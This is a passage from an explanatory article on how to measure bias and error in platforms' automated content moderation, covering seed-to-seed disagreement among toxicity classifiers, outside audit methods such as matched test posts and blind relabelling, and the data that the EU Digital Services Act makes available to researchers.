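| Share of all posts removed | 5.9% | 17.6% | 9.8% |

Under either policy, the company could truthfully report that its classifier was equally accurate for both parties. But B's supporters would lose 1,760 posts under one policy and 980 under the other, and readers could not tell from the accuracy figures that anyone had chosen between the two policies.

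If an auditor relabelled the posts under the second policy, the 800 posts about postal voting that the first classifier removed would count as mistakes. The classifier's rate of wrongful removal for B would rise from 2% to 10.7%, or 960 of 9,000 permitted posts, while the rate for A would stay at 2%. This would not show which policy was better. The Nature study's Republican-only ratings were a similar check, because they replaced the fact-checkers' standard with one that conservatives would be more likely to accept.

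### Equally accurate models that disagree

Chance can also make moderation look biased. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained one small language model 40 times to detect toxic text. They used the same labelled examples each time and changed only the random seed, a number that determines some of the model's starting values and the order in which it sees the examples. They discarded five versions whose accuracy fell below a standard based on a leading public model, and tested the other 35 on texts from four collections.

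The versions gave conflicting classifications for 34% of the texts. For a second model, trained on different data and compared across 16 versions, the figure was 24%.

These percentages depend partly on how many versions the researchers compared, since each additional version is another chance for disagreement. A platform usually cares more about what would happen if it replaced one version with another. On average, any two of the 35 versions disagreed on 8.3% of the texts, so a replacement would change about 830 decisions in 10,000. Live traffic would probably produce fewer changes, because several of the collections contained texts chosen or written to be difficult. The leading public model was right only 58% to 68% of the time on three of those collections.

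The versions' classifications differed more on texts that had also divided human annotators. But they sometimes differed even when every annotator had agreed, so ambiguous language explains only part of the inconsistency. Gomez and colleagues compare such a system to a judge who flips a coin, and argue that it violates due process even when the decision happens to be right. Human moderators are inconsistent too, but a user cannot tell from a single classifier's decision that an equally accurate classifier would have left the post up.

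The effects of chance tend to even out between political parties over many independent decisions, but a platform may train a classifier once and then use it on millions of posts. If that version happens to react to a party's slogan, it will keep removing posts with the slogan until engineers replace it, and the party's supporters will see a consistent pattern. Engineers could look for the cause by training the classifier several times with different random seeds. A gap between the parties caused by the labels should appear in nearly every version, while one caused by chance would vary in size or direction.

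Gomez and colleagues found that chance affected some groups more than others. In their first experiment, the versions gave conflicting results for about 35% of the texts attacking LGBTQ people and about 30% of those attacking women or men. In the second, conflicting results were more than twice as common for racist texts as for sexist ones. Neither experiment tested posts about political parties.

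### Tests that outsiders can run

Researchers without access to a platform's records can publish matched pairs of posts that are identical except for the party or group they mention. They should publish the two versions from similar accounts in random order and record which ones the platform removes. If the real removal rates were 20% and 30%, they would need about 300 posts of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

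A platform might mistake hundreds of similar posts for spam, and testing a hate speech rule means publishing hate speech. Global Witness avoided publishing it in Ethiopia by submitting advertisements that it could cancel before anyone saw them. The two versions of a test post also have to be equivalent under the rules. A post praising Hamas and one praising the Israeli army are not equivalent, because only Hamas is on Meta's terrorism list.

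In a second kind of test, annotators relabel a sample of real posts without seeing who wrote them or what the platform decided. The sample must include posts the platform left up. The complaints Human Rights Watch collected during the Gaza war could not provide these. People from both sides should judge each post, first under the platform's policy and then under a plausible alternative.

The same method can measure errors by language if native speakers label the posts. Researchers need to count missed violations as well as wrongful removals, or a language with no classifier could look like the best served.

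Outsiders usually cannot see posts that a platform has removed, but they can save public posts soon after publication and check later which ones have disappeared. The Nature researchers did something similar when they recorded users' posts before checking for suspensions. This method misses posts that the platform blocks immediately, and users will have deleted some of the posts that disappear. The method also works only where the platform lets researchers collect public posts in bulk.

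### What European law makes available

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to submit each moderation decision and the reasons for it to a public database. The database does not include the posts, as *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) notes. Researchers can count removals by platform and type of violation, but they cannot relabel the posts or find out which party's supporters wrote them.

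TikTok reports nearly 350 times as many moderation actions per user as X, but its explanations are not correspondingly more detailed. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) also found records from TikTok, Facebook, Snapchat and LinkedIn according to which the platform acted before the user published the content.

Platforms must also publish summary reports, and since early 2026 they have had to use a common template whose categories match those in the database. Researchers can now look for mismatches between the two, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). The reports should include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation, which the template breaks down by language. These figures are the closest thing to a public test of whether a platform's classifiers work as well in Hungarian, for example,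 as in English.

Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about users' content or accounts in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The reversals show that mistakes are common, but they don't measure the error rate, because many users never appeal.

The largest platforms also publish annual assessments of the risks they create, along with outside audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) introduces a public library where people can search these documents with an AI assistant and find the relevant pages. The library makes long legal reports easier to compare, but it doesn't contain data that the companies left out.

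The law's most promising provision allows vetted researchers to request non-public data. Catalina Goanta, Adriana Iamnitchi and a colleague applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, to study paid political content on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. Their request included TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines and posts that users had reported, which together might have let them check the company's decisions against its detailed rules.

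The Irish regulator, which oversees TikTok, rejected the application in February 2026 on five of seven criteria. The team had not even proved its academic status, because its documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) accept that they applied too early and that such sensitive data needs strict safeguards. They advise other researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and involve their universities' lawyers and security staff from the start.

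Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller that Bruns reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). Successful applicants may study only systemic risks to the EU, so this access would be of little use to someone investigating Amharic posts in Ethiopia. Comparing two platforms requires two applications. Researchers also have to guess what to ask for, because platforms' catalogues of their data are still superficial. Some have asked for the results of platforms' own experiments with changes to their systems, which could show how a new threshold affected different groups of users.
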